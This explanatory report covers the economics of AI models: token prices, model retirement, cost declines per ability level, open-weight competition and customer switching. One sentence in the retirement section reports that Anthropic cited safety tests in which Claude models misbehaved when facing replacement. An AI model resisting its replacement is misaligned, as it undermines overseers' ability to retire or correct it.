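OpenAI has cut other prices too. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens when it launched in 2020, according to the billing-software company Metronome, and OpenAI reduced this to $20 in 2022. In autumn 2026, it sold GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The input price was about a fifth below the list price, but the model still cost twice as much as GPT-6 Sol.

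### Why companies retire models

GPT-4.5 was far more expensive than o3, but OpenAI withdrew it instead of cutting its price. At launch in February 2025, it cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. OpenAI described it as very large and compute-intensive, and warned developers that it might not keep offering the model through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million tokens of input and $8 per million of output. It told developers that the new model matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, and gave them three months to switch. API access to GPT-4.5 ended on 14 July.

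A company could instead sell its old models cheaply for years. Storing a model costs almost nothing, but a model can only answer requests while it is loaded in the memory of working chips. The chips spend much of the time it takes to generate a token reading the model's parameters from that memory. They can use a single reading to generate the next token for many requests at once, called a batch, so large batches make each token much cheaper.

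Suppose a model runs on a server with eight chips that cost $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour in total. The server reads the parameters 20 times a second, and each reading produces one token for every request in the batch. The company charges $10 per million output tokens.

| | Popular model | Little-used model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in each batch | 200 | 5 |
| Output tokens per hour | 14.4 million | 360,000 |
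| Cost per million output tokens | $1.67 | $66.67 |
| Revenue per hour | $144 | $3.60 |

Each token from the little-used model costs 40 times as much to produce, although both models run on the same hardware. In practice the gap is smaller, because each step takes longer with a large batch. At $10 per million tokens, the company needs about 33 requests at a time to pay for the server, and if it cuts the price to $2, it needs about 167. A low price therefore covers the cost of the server only if the model has many users, and an old model is usually losing users.

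A company can run an unpopular model on fewer servers, but it still needs at least one, plus a spare in case of a fault. When chips are scarce, it could earn more by using those servers for a newer model. Engineers also have to adapt each model to new chips and software, and safety staff have to protect it against new forms of misuse. Anthropic said in November 2025 that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

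Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It announced the retirement of Claude 3 Opus in June 2025 and withdrew it from general API sale in January 2026, 22 months after launch. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was available for about 12 months. Companies do not always retire models in order of age. OpenAI's rate card for business users of ChatGPT in October 2026 still included GPT-5.2 but no longer included the newer GPT-5.4.

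### Users who want to keep an old model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Most of them paid a flat subscription, so they could not show how much they valued GPT-4o by paying more for it. Developers, who pay by the token, could still buy access to a version of it in March.

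In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the parameters of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally. It also mentioned safety tests in which Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement.

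Storing a model's parameters is cheap because it doesn't occupy the chips that run models. Keeping a model available is a bigger commitment. Anthropic has done this for Claude 3 Opus, which paying subscribers can still use and developers can request access to.

### Selling several sizes at once

In October 2026 Anthropic's current range had four sizes of model. Fable 5.1 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10, and Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. Anthropic advised customers to use Haiku for simple tasks, Sonnet for most business software and Opus for the most complex reasoning. OpenAI's prices varied more widely. GPT-6 Astra cost 100 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

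A company that sells models in a range of sizes can charge customers according to what they are willing to pay, which economists call price discrimination. Suppose a law firm would pay 50 cents for a large model's answer to a question and 10 cents for a small model's, while ten shops would each pay 5 cents for an answer from either model. Each customer asks one question, and an answer costs the company 2 cents with the large model and 1 cent with the small one.

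If the company sells only the large model, it can charge 50 cents and make a profit of 48 cents from the law firm alone, or charge 5 cents, sell to everyone and make 33 cents. It does better by also selling the small model at 5 cents. The shops buy the small model, which brings in a profit of 40 cents. The law firm could now pay 5 cents for a small-model answer worth 10 cents to it, so the company has to lower the large model's price to 45 cents to keep the firm from switching. The company then makes 43 cents from the law firm and 83 cents in total.

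In the same example, if the small model improves until the law firm values its answers at 40 cents, the company can charge no more than 15 cents for the large one. A developer that improves its cheap models may therefore have to lower the price of its flagship, unless the flagship improves as well.

Larger models also cost more to run, so part of the price difference between sizes covers costs. Developers do not publish these costs, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the difference is extra profit. The same uncertainty applies when companies charge different prices for one model. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait and double for faster answers from Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges some business customers six times the standard rate for the fastest version of GPT-6 Astra. Customers in a hurry may be willing to pay more, but they also cost more to serve, because fast answers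 usually require processing fewer requests at once.

### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price of each one, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, for 1 cent. If its successor costs $5 per million but writes 7,000 tokens of reasoning before its 1,000-token answer, the same question costs 4 cents.

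Customers pay for this reasoning as output, even if they never see it. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, describes a developer who switched to a reasoning model from Google. The daily bill rose from a few thousand Korean won to between 150,000 and 200,000 won ($100–140), even though the developer was using the service less.

Two models with the same list price can also cost different amounts to use. Google charges the same per token for Gemini 4 Carbon as for Argon, but Carbon uses more tokens because it reasons for longer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026). Customers can often choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and a higher setting can raise the total bill at the same price per token.

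A more expensive model can also make up for its price by using fewer tokens. The software developer Simon Willison quotes results from a coding test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-6 Astra's list price per token was at least twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but with both at their highest effort settings, Astra cost about as much to run and scored two points higher.

GPT-6.2 Astra is priced 20% lower per token than GPT-6 Astra and uses fewer tokens. According to OpenAI, it beat GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost, a larger saving than the price cut alone would produce. Harvey, a legal software company, measured 34.5% fewer output tokens on its own tests, which would cut spending on output by nearly half at the new price.

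The price of repeated input also matters, because when an AI agent works through a long task, the software resends the history at every step, as it does in a conversation. Companies charge much less for this text if they have cached it, meaning they have kept the results of processing it. An agent that goes through 100,000 tokens of history 50 times uses 5 million input tokens, which would cost $40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price but $2 at its cached price. The same cached tokens cost $5 with GPT-6 Astra, so the cached price fell by 60%, three times the cut in the headline price.

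## How fast does a given level of ability become cheap, and why?

Customers pay far less each year for answers of the same quality, mostly because they can switch to newer, cheaper models. Researchers measure how quickly the price falls by choosing a test score and tracking the lowest price of any model that reaches it.

### Following one test score

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. The table lists each model that set a new low price for that score, based on data Epoch AI published in 2025. Prices are per million tokens, three quarters input and one quarter output.

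| Date | Model | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The lowest price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI estimated the yearly rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the prices, which gave a 40-fold fall per year. It did the same for other scores and for five more tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. The results ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Some of the lines are fitted to only four or five models, so a single very cheap release can change the slope a lot.

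In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a newer Epoch AI study, Roodman and Bye (2026) measure the cost of answering a test question instead of the price of a token. They report that this cost fell 13-fold a year across five tests, 16- to 19-fold in mathematics, and 7- to 10-fold in games and puzzles. In January 2025, an OpenAI model (o3-mini, judging by the date) could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

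The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye find that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

The two studies used different tests and periods, and the earlier one left out reasoning models, so the difference between 50-fold and 13-fold does not mean that the fall in prices has slowed.

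### What a test score leaves out

A cheap model may match an expensive one on a test without being as useful. Developers sometimes train on test questions by accident, or choose training material that suits a well-known test. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, checked nine widely used tests and found signs of this problem in six. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the gaps between them. By one of Zhu's methods, the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 59% to 32%.

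Zhu also estimated how the typical price per token changed across all models of equal ability, not just the cheapest, using about 21,000 list prices and scores from 64 tests. The main estimate is a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. By comparison, a 13-fold fall in a year is a fall of 92%. Zhu's estimate is smaller partly because it averages over all models on sale, and many customers do not buy the cheapest. But even the lowest price in Zhu's data for a fixed level of ability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level.

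*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) allowed for differences in token use by calculating the cost of running a whole test, including reasoning tokens. It found that the cost of a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but this is weak evidence against the faster estimates because Zhu's token counts all came from the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

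| Study | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token for a given score | 50-fold (median) |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, cheapest models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Typical price per token at equal ability | 1.7-fold |

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which would keep the cost of inference high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability still falls fast. Both can be true, since Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a test became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as every score already reached became cheaper to match.

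None of these measures includes the wages of a person who checks the model's work. If a report costs $20 to check and the model's price for writing it falls from $1 to 10 cents, the customer's total cost falls by only about 4%.

### Why the price falls

Better chips make every model cheaper to run. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same amount of computing costs about a third less after a year. That drop is much too small to explain a 5-fold fall in price, let alone a 13-fold one.

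More efficient serving lowers the cost of running a model on the same chips. OpenAI gave this as the reason for its 80% cut in the price of o3. A model's design can also lower the cost. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computing it would need if it used them all.

Developers have also learned to get the same ability from much smaller models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 44% on a test of general knowledge and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. By September 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with only 3 billion parameters scored 64% and cost 8 cents. One reason, according to the investment firm a16z, is that developers now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla study recommended. Chinchilla's ratio of text to model size gives the best model for a fixed amount of training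 compute. But a company that expects billions of requests can save money overall by spending more to train a smaller model, because each request then costs less to run.

Zhu's data fit this explanation. Most of the price drop in 2025 came in a few months when new models went on sale, including small ones such as GPT-5 nano. The prices of models already on the market barely changed.

The remaining cause is competition, which can force sellers to accept thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated it from the others by comparing all models with open-weight models alone. They assumed that the price of an open-weight model stays close to the cost of serving it and falls only when technology improves. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, they put the difference down to competition. They then divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in chips, which left the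 contribution of better models and software. The causes multiply to give the total:

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better models and software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Better models and software account for the largest share of the price decline on both tests. The effect of competition is much less certain. On the science questions, the 90% confidence interval is 2.4- to 11.5-fold for all models and 2.2- to 9.6-fold for open-weight models, so the true difference between the two groups could be zero.

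Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also credits software with nearly all of the price decline and chips with almost none. But Du has only 62 hand-collected prices over time, and the method attributes whatever chips don't explain to technical progress, so it could count a cut in profit margins as better software. Du dates the start of competition-driven price falls to May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million input tokens.

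Company accounts contain little evidence that margins have been shrinking. Anthropic's gross margin roughly doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026 despite a large cut in Opus's price, so its costs must have fallen faster than its prices. Competition may still have helped lower prices, since a company without rivals could have kept all the savings.

### How followers catch up

Later developers save money partly by using methods that others have published. DeepSeek, for example, published how it reduced the memory its model needs for long texts, divided the model into specialised parts and trained it to predict several tokens at once. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits these techniques with helping DeepSeek build the best open pretrained model of its time with a tenth of the compute used for the next best, Meta's Llama 3.

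A follower can also distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the good answers. A developer distilling its own model has more information, because it can also see the probability the model assigned to every possible token. Some companies also make copying harder by showing only a summary of their model's reasoning.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek wrote that year that it did not deliberately use text from OpenAI's models in pretraining, although some of the web pages it collected contained such text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Critics replied that the American companies had themselves trained on other people's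 books and websites without permission.

If Anthropic's count is right and the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, they would have cost about $800,000 at $25 per million output tokens, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But a follower still needs a capable pretrained model, and outsiders do not know how much these answers improved the accused companies' models. Gundlach and colleagues say distillation may account for part of the gain from better models and software, but they do not measure it separately.

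Open-weight releases bring in competitors even faster, since a host doesn't need to train anything. Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and began selling access the same day, at half price, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many hosts offer the same models. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张, 2026) describes what followed, using figures from Epoch AI. Rival hosts appeared within hours, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's token sales fell from 88% to 22%. Its daily sales fell by 70%, although total use of the model rose by 17%.

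### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. In Epoch AI's scores, Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, six months after Sonnet's release, also by Epoch AI's scores. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1.

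Three examples on different tests cannot establish a trend, but they roughly match the lag of a few months to a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. These figures all cover models from 2025 or earlier, and the lag may have changed since.

Open-weight models usually cost much less. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3's price at about a twentieth of GPT-4o's for similar performance. Epoch AI's data suggest a smaller gap, with the latest GPT-4o at $4.38 per million tokens, about nine times DeepSeek-V3's $0.48. In 2026, a standard task mostly cost $0.04 to $0.50 with leading Chinese models, compared with roughly $2 to $4 with the most expensive Claude models, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), which draws on Rhodium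 Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026). Those models differ in quality as well as price. In November 2025, closed models still got the best scores on GPQA Diamond, while open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost.

### What Chinese developers earn

Low prices have brought Chinese developers many users but comparatively little revenue. The table gives annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) in September 2026. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of model access and leave out much of their other AI business.

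| Company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5–1 billion |

DeepSeek's figure is a range because Rhodium's estimate, reported in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), is half of Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Revenue therefore understates how widely people use these models. If a Chinese model costs a tenth as much as an American one, its maker earns a tenth as much from the same amount of use, even if it makes every sale itself.

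Z.ai's gross margin on pay-per-use sales was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up from 18.9% in 2025. DeepSeek's margin on its V4 models was an estimated 70–80%. It serves its models so efficiently that it can earn this margin even at low prices.

Consumer apps do not fill the gap. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but Chinese subscriptions are cheap. At MiniMax, about 6% of users paid in the first nine months of 2025, and its consumer business had a gross margin of only 4.7%.

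Some developers now want a share of what hosts earn. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under a licence that requires companies to make a separate agreement with it if they sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue. It is reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. Goldman Sachs has suggested that other Chinese developers could charge too, according to Dina (2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Such fees would raise the price of open-weight models, making them less of a threat to closed ones. For example, a host that needs 70 cents to cover its costs would have to charge $1 if it paid Moonshot 30%. Moonshot may struggle to enforce its licence, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's parameters.

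### How long the premium lasts

The maker of a frontier model can charge a premium until another model matches it. Suppose the maker sells an answer for $1 that costs 15 cents to produce, and hosts then begin selling equally good answers from an open-weight model for 20 cents. To keep customers who are willing to switch, the maker has to match that price, which cuts its margin on each answer from 85 cents to 5. The premium therefore lasts about as long as other models take to catch up, and if that lag shrinks from six months to three, the maker has half as long to earn it.

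If the maker keeps its list price unchanged, some customers leave, and others stay for reasons other than the quality of the answers.

A seller could charge more than the host of an equally able open model because a business may pay extra for faster answers, fewer interruptions or a contract that makes the seller responsible for protecting its data. Integration can matter even more. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that competition pushes down the price of tokens, while software connections and an assistant's stored memory of past work can keep margins up. A company that has connected an assistant to its email, documents and accounting system has to redo that work if it switches.

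GLM 5.3 Flash offers some evidence that customers consider more than price. Of the 26 rival hosts, 18 charged at least as much as Z.ai for the same model, so they presumably hoped to attract customers in other ways. For security reasons, a bank may prefer a large American supplier to an unfamiliar host, but it can also run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone.

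A leading company can also compete with open-weight models by selling a cheap model of its own. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at every level of ability. OpenAI released the model that made a 75% score on GPQA Diamond 725 times cheaper. A customer who switched to it stayed with OpenAI and paid a small fraction of a cent for an answer that had cost 30 cents.

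## Do customers pay for the newest model when a cheaper one would do?

Most tokens go to models that are cheaper and less capable than the best available, but the best models probably bring in most of the revenue. Whether a customer pays extra depends largely on how much a mistake would cost.

The best public data on these choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every model developer and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Customers can switch models by changing one line of code. They are mostly software developers, who probably switch more readily than other buyers. The data exclude ChatGPT and other consumer apps, as well as large companies that buy directly from model developers.

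### How quickly buyers move

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Use of a better model jumped when it came out and levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers quickly left Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model did not visibly change. Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost customers at the time, so Gemini probably attracted new work.

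*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this analysis to December 2025. The ten most popular models that month handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February.

A newer study, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), covers February 2024 to October 2026 and measures spending as well as tokens. It found that a typical frontier model loses half its share of spending within 12 weeks, counting from its fourth week on sale. After a year it keeps about 4% of that share. Its revenue falls much less than its share because total spending on OpenRouter has grown fast.

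Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the lost share to newer models from rivals, whereas Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took customers mainly from its own predecessor. Both findings can be right, because Fradkin looked at the weeks around single releases, while Zhang and colleagues added up the effects of dozens of releases over a year. Zhang and colleagues' estimate also depends on which older models they use as a fixed point of comparison, and it ranges from about half to nine tenths under other choices.

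Customers replace models much faster for some kinds of work than for others. A frontier model loses half its share of programming work in 9 weeks, of finance work in 19 weeks and of role-play in 29 weeks. Zhang and colleagues found no decline in share for translation during the first year.

Some customers keep using the same model for months. *State of AI* (2026), a report on OpenRouter's data up to November 2025, found that about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the same model five months later. People who started later left sooner. The report's explanation is that customers tend to stay with the first model that solves their problem.

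Many companies use several models but rely mostly on one. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has more large, established customers than OpenRouter. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so a firm using several models may have used only OpenAI's.

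### How much price matters

Fradkin did not estimate how customers respond to price, but the other three studies did:

| Study | Data | What it compares | Extra use when the price is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | OpenRouter, to November 2025 | Different models, regardless of quality | 0.5–0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenRouter, February 2024 to May 2026 | Different models, allowing for ability | About 7% |
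| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter, April to December 2025 | The same open-weight model at different hosts | About 11% |

The first estimate is so low partly because expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues correct for test scores but not for advantages that tests miss, so their figure may also be too low. Demirer and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing identical models across hosts. But switching hosts is easier than switching models, and OpenRouter's software often picks the cheaper host automatically. Their figure therefore overstates how much total use would grow if every price fell.

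Ability matters far more than price in these data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price raises its share of tokens by about 60%, while improving its ability by one standard deviation, roughly a year's progress for the typical model in use, multiplies its share by about 15.

Use of two OpenAI models rose sharply when their prices fell in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had launched three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July: Sol, the most capable, Terra, in the middle, and Luna, the cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, bringing the total reduction to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*.

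At those prices, customers spent roughly 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because the models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began. About three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from customers switching from other developers.

Sol stayed at full price during the promotion and its use rose slightly, so few of its customers can have left for the cheaper models, even though those were 60% or 90% off. Sol's customers still cared about price, since use of Sol jumped as soon as its own half-price offer began on 17 August.

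### When a small improvement is worth a high price

A customer who tried two models on single steps would hardly notice if one was right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. But if an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and one mistake ruins the job, the first model completes about 37% of its jobs (0.99^100) and the second about 90%.

Suppose the first model costs $1 per job, the second costs $10, and repairing a failed job takes $50 worth of an engineer's time. Including repairs, the average job costs about $33 with the first model and $15 with the second, so the more expensive model is the better buy.

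The result changes if software can detect failures at no cost. The customer can then rerun the cheap model until it succeeds, which on average takes 2.7 attempts and costs $2.73. Agents can also correct some of their own mistakes, which narrows the gap between the two models. Paying more makes the most sense for long jobs in which errors are hard to spot and expensive to fix.

Sorting customers' messages into orders, questions and complaints takes only one step. Reading a million 500-token messages costs $5,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $50 with GPT-6 Luna. The extra $4,950 is wasted if both models sort equally well. If Astra makes 1,000 fewer mistakes, it is worth the extra money only when each mistake costs the company more than $4.95.

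Buyers on OpenRouter behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a model multiplies its share by about 20 in programming, where agents do long jobs, but less than doubles it in trivia. Demirer and colleagues found that, on average, programmers used the most capable models and translators the least capable. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while those doing search engine optimisation (making websites rank higher in search results) paid $1.40.

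Legal customers paid only $0.16, although legal mistakes can be expensive. Much of their work is presumably simple, such as finding a clause in a contract. What customers pay seems to depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the importance of the field.

### Resistance to AI bills

In 2026 many companies began to question how much they were spending on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

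Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics*, a company blog post. From June, it limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. That still allows each employee $18,000 a year per tool, so Uber was controlling its spending rather than giving up on expensive models.

Other customers turned to cheaper suppliers. In July 2026, a CNBC investigation cited by Forkast found that Chinese models handled 46% of the tokens US businesses used on OpenRouter. In December 2025, open-weight models from all countries handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to Demirer and colleagues. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real shift.

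Companies moved in large numbers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. Their costs then surged as Anthropic began charging by use. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that rivals still found it hard to displace Claude Code.

### Sending easy requests to cheap models

With routing, a company uses software to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The software may follow simple rules, such as sending all translation to the cheap model, or use a small model to estimate how difficult each request is. Another method is to try the cheap model first and send the request to the expensive one if the answer fails a test.

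Suppose a company makes 1,000 requests, of which 800 are easy. The expensive model costs 5 cents per request and the cheap one 0.1 cent. Sending everything to the expensive model costs $50, while sending the easy requests to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one costs $10.80. The maker of the expensive model loses 80% of its revenue from this customer, but it still receives $10 of the $10.80.

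Real routers save less because they make mistakes. If one sends a hard request to the cheap model, the customer may get a bad answer or have to pay for a second attempt. But as cheap models improve, they can handle more of the requests that once needed an expensive one.

Companies that switch to cheaper models do not always spend less. In *The Substitution Wave in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the legal software company Harvey and the coding-tool maker Cursor replaced some frontier models with cheaper ones. Companies that did this tended to spend the savings on more tokens for each task. The makers of frontier models still lose revenue, because the extra tokens come from cheaper models.

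### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, but the dollar increase fell less sharply, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Quarterly figures do not show when the growth happened. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was already running at $65 billion a year in July, or about $16.3 billion a quarter. If that is right, revenue grew very little between July and September. Growth then picked up, and revenue reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October.

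Mowshowitz supports the view that customers preferred rival models by pointing to the unpopularity of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. But Astra came out in September, so it cannot explain a weak July and August. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, launched in early July, fit the timing better.

During the GPT-5.6 promotion, most large developers' token counts on OpenRouter rose, but Anthropic's did not. A seasonal lull should have affected all developers, so this suggests a problem specific to Anthropic. However, OpenRouter handles only a small part of Anthropic's sales, and the discounts may have drawn some customers away.

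Besides customers' worries about data retention, companies' new spending limits and Anthropic's own prices may have slowed growth. Opus 5, released in July, cost half as much per token as Fable 5, so customers who switched to it could halve their spending without using fewer tokens.

The recovery has more than one possible explanation. By October, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which fits the view that model quality had held the company back. But Opus 5.5 was also 20% cheaper than Opus 5, and any summer lull would have ended by then.

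### How much depends on having the best model

Most of the market, measured in tokens, does not need the best model. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* reports that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2026 went to models below the state of the art. The six models that handled most of the traffic offered about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

The best models have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. If the 84% of tokens from cheaper models cost 2.5% as much per token as the 16% from the best models, the best models would receive 88% of all spending. That is probably too high, because many frontier models cost less than Fable 5. But even if the cheaper tokens cost a tenth as much as the others, the best models would still receive about two thirds.

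These shares apply only to OpenRouter. Large companies that buy directly from a developer probably switch more slowly. People who subscribe to an app often use whichever model its maker sets as the default, so they may move to a new model without choosing it.

A company that falls slightly behind for a few months also does not lose all this revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue nearly stopped growing during the summer of 2026 but did not collapse. A company that released nothing for a year would be in much greater danger. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model has lost about 96% of its share of spending a year after its release, mostly to newer models from rivals.

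## Does a model earn back its cost before it is replaced?

A frontier model usually has only a few months to earn back its development cost before customers start switching to a better one. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not earn back its cost in 2025, but Anthropic's models probably did in the first half of 2026, when the company kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for inference.

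### Treating each model as a company

A developer can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. Dario Amodei made this argument in August 2025 on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much as the one before and again brings in twice its cost a year later. The last row of the table extends the example to a year in which training costs stop rising.

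| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, if costs level off | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

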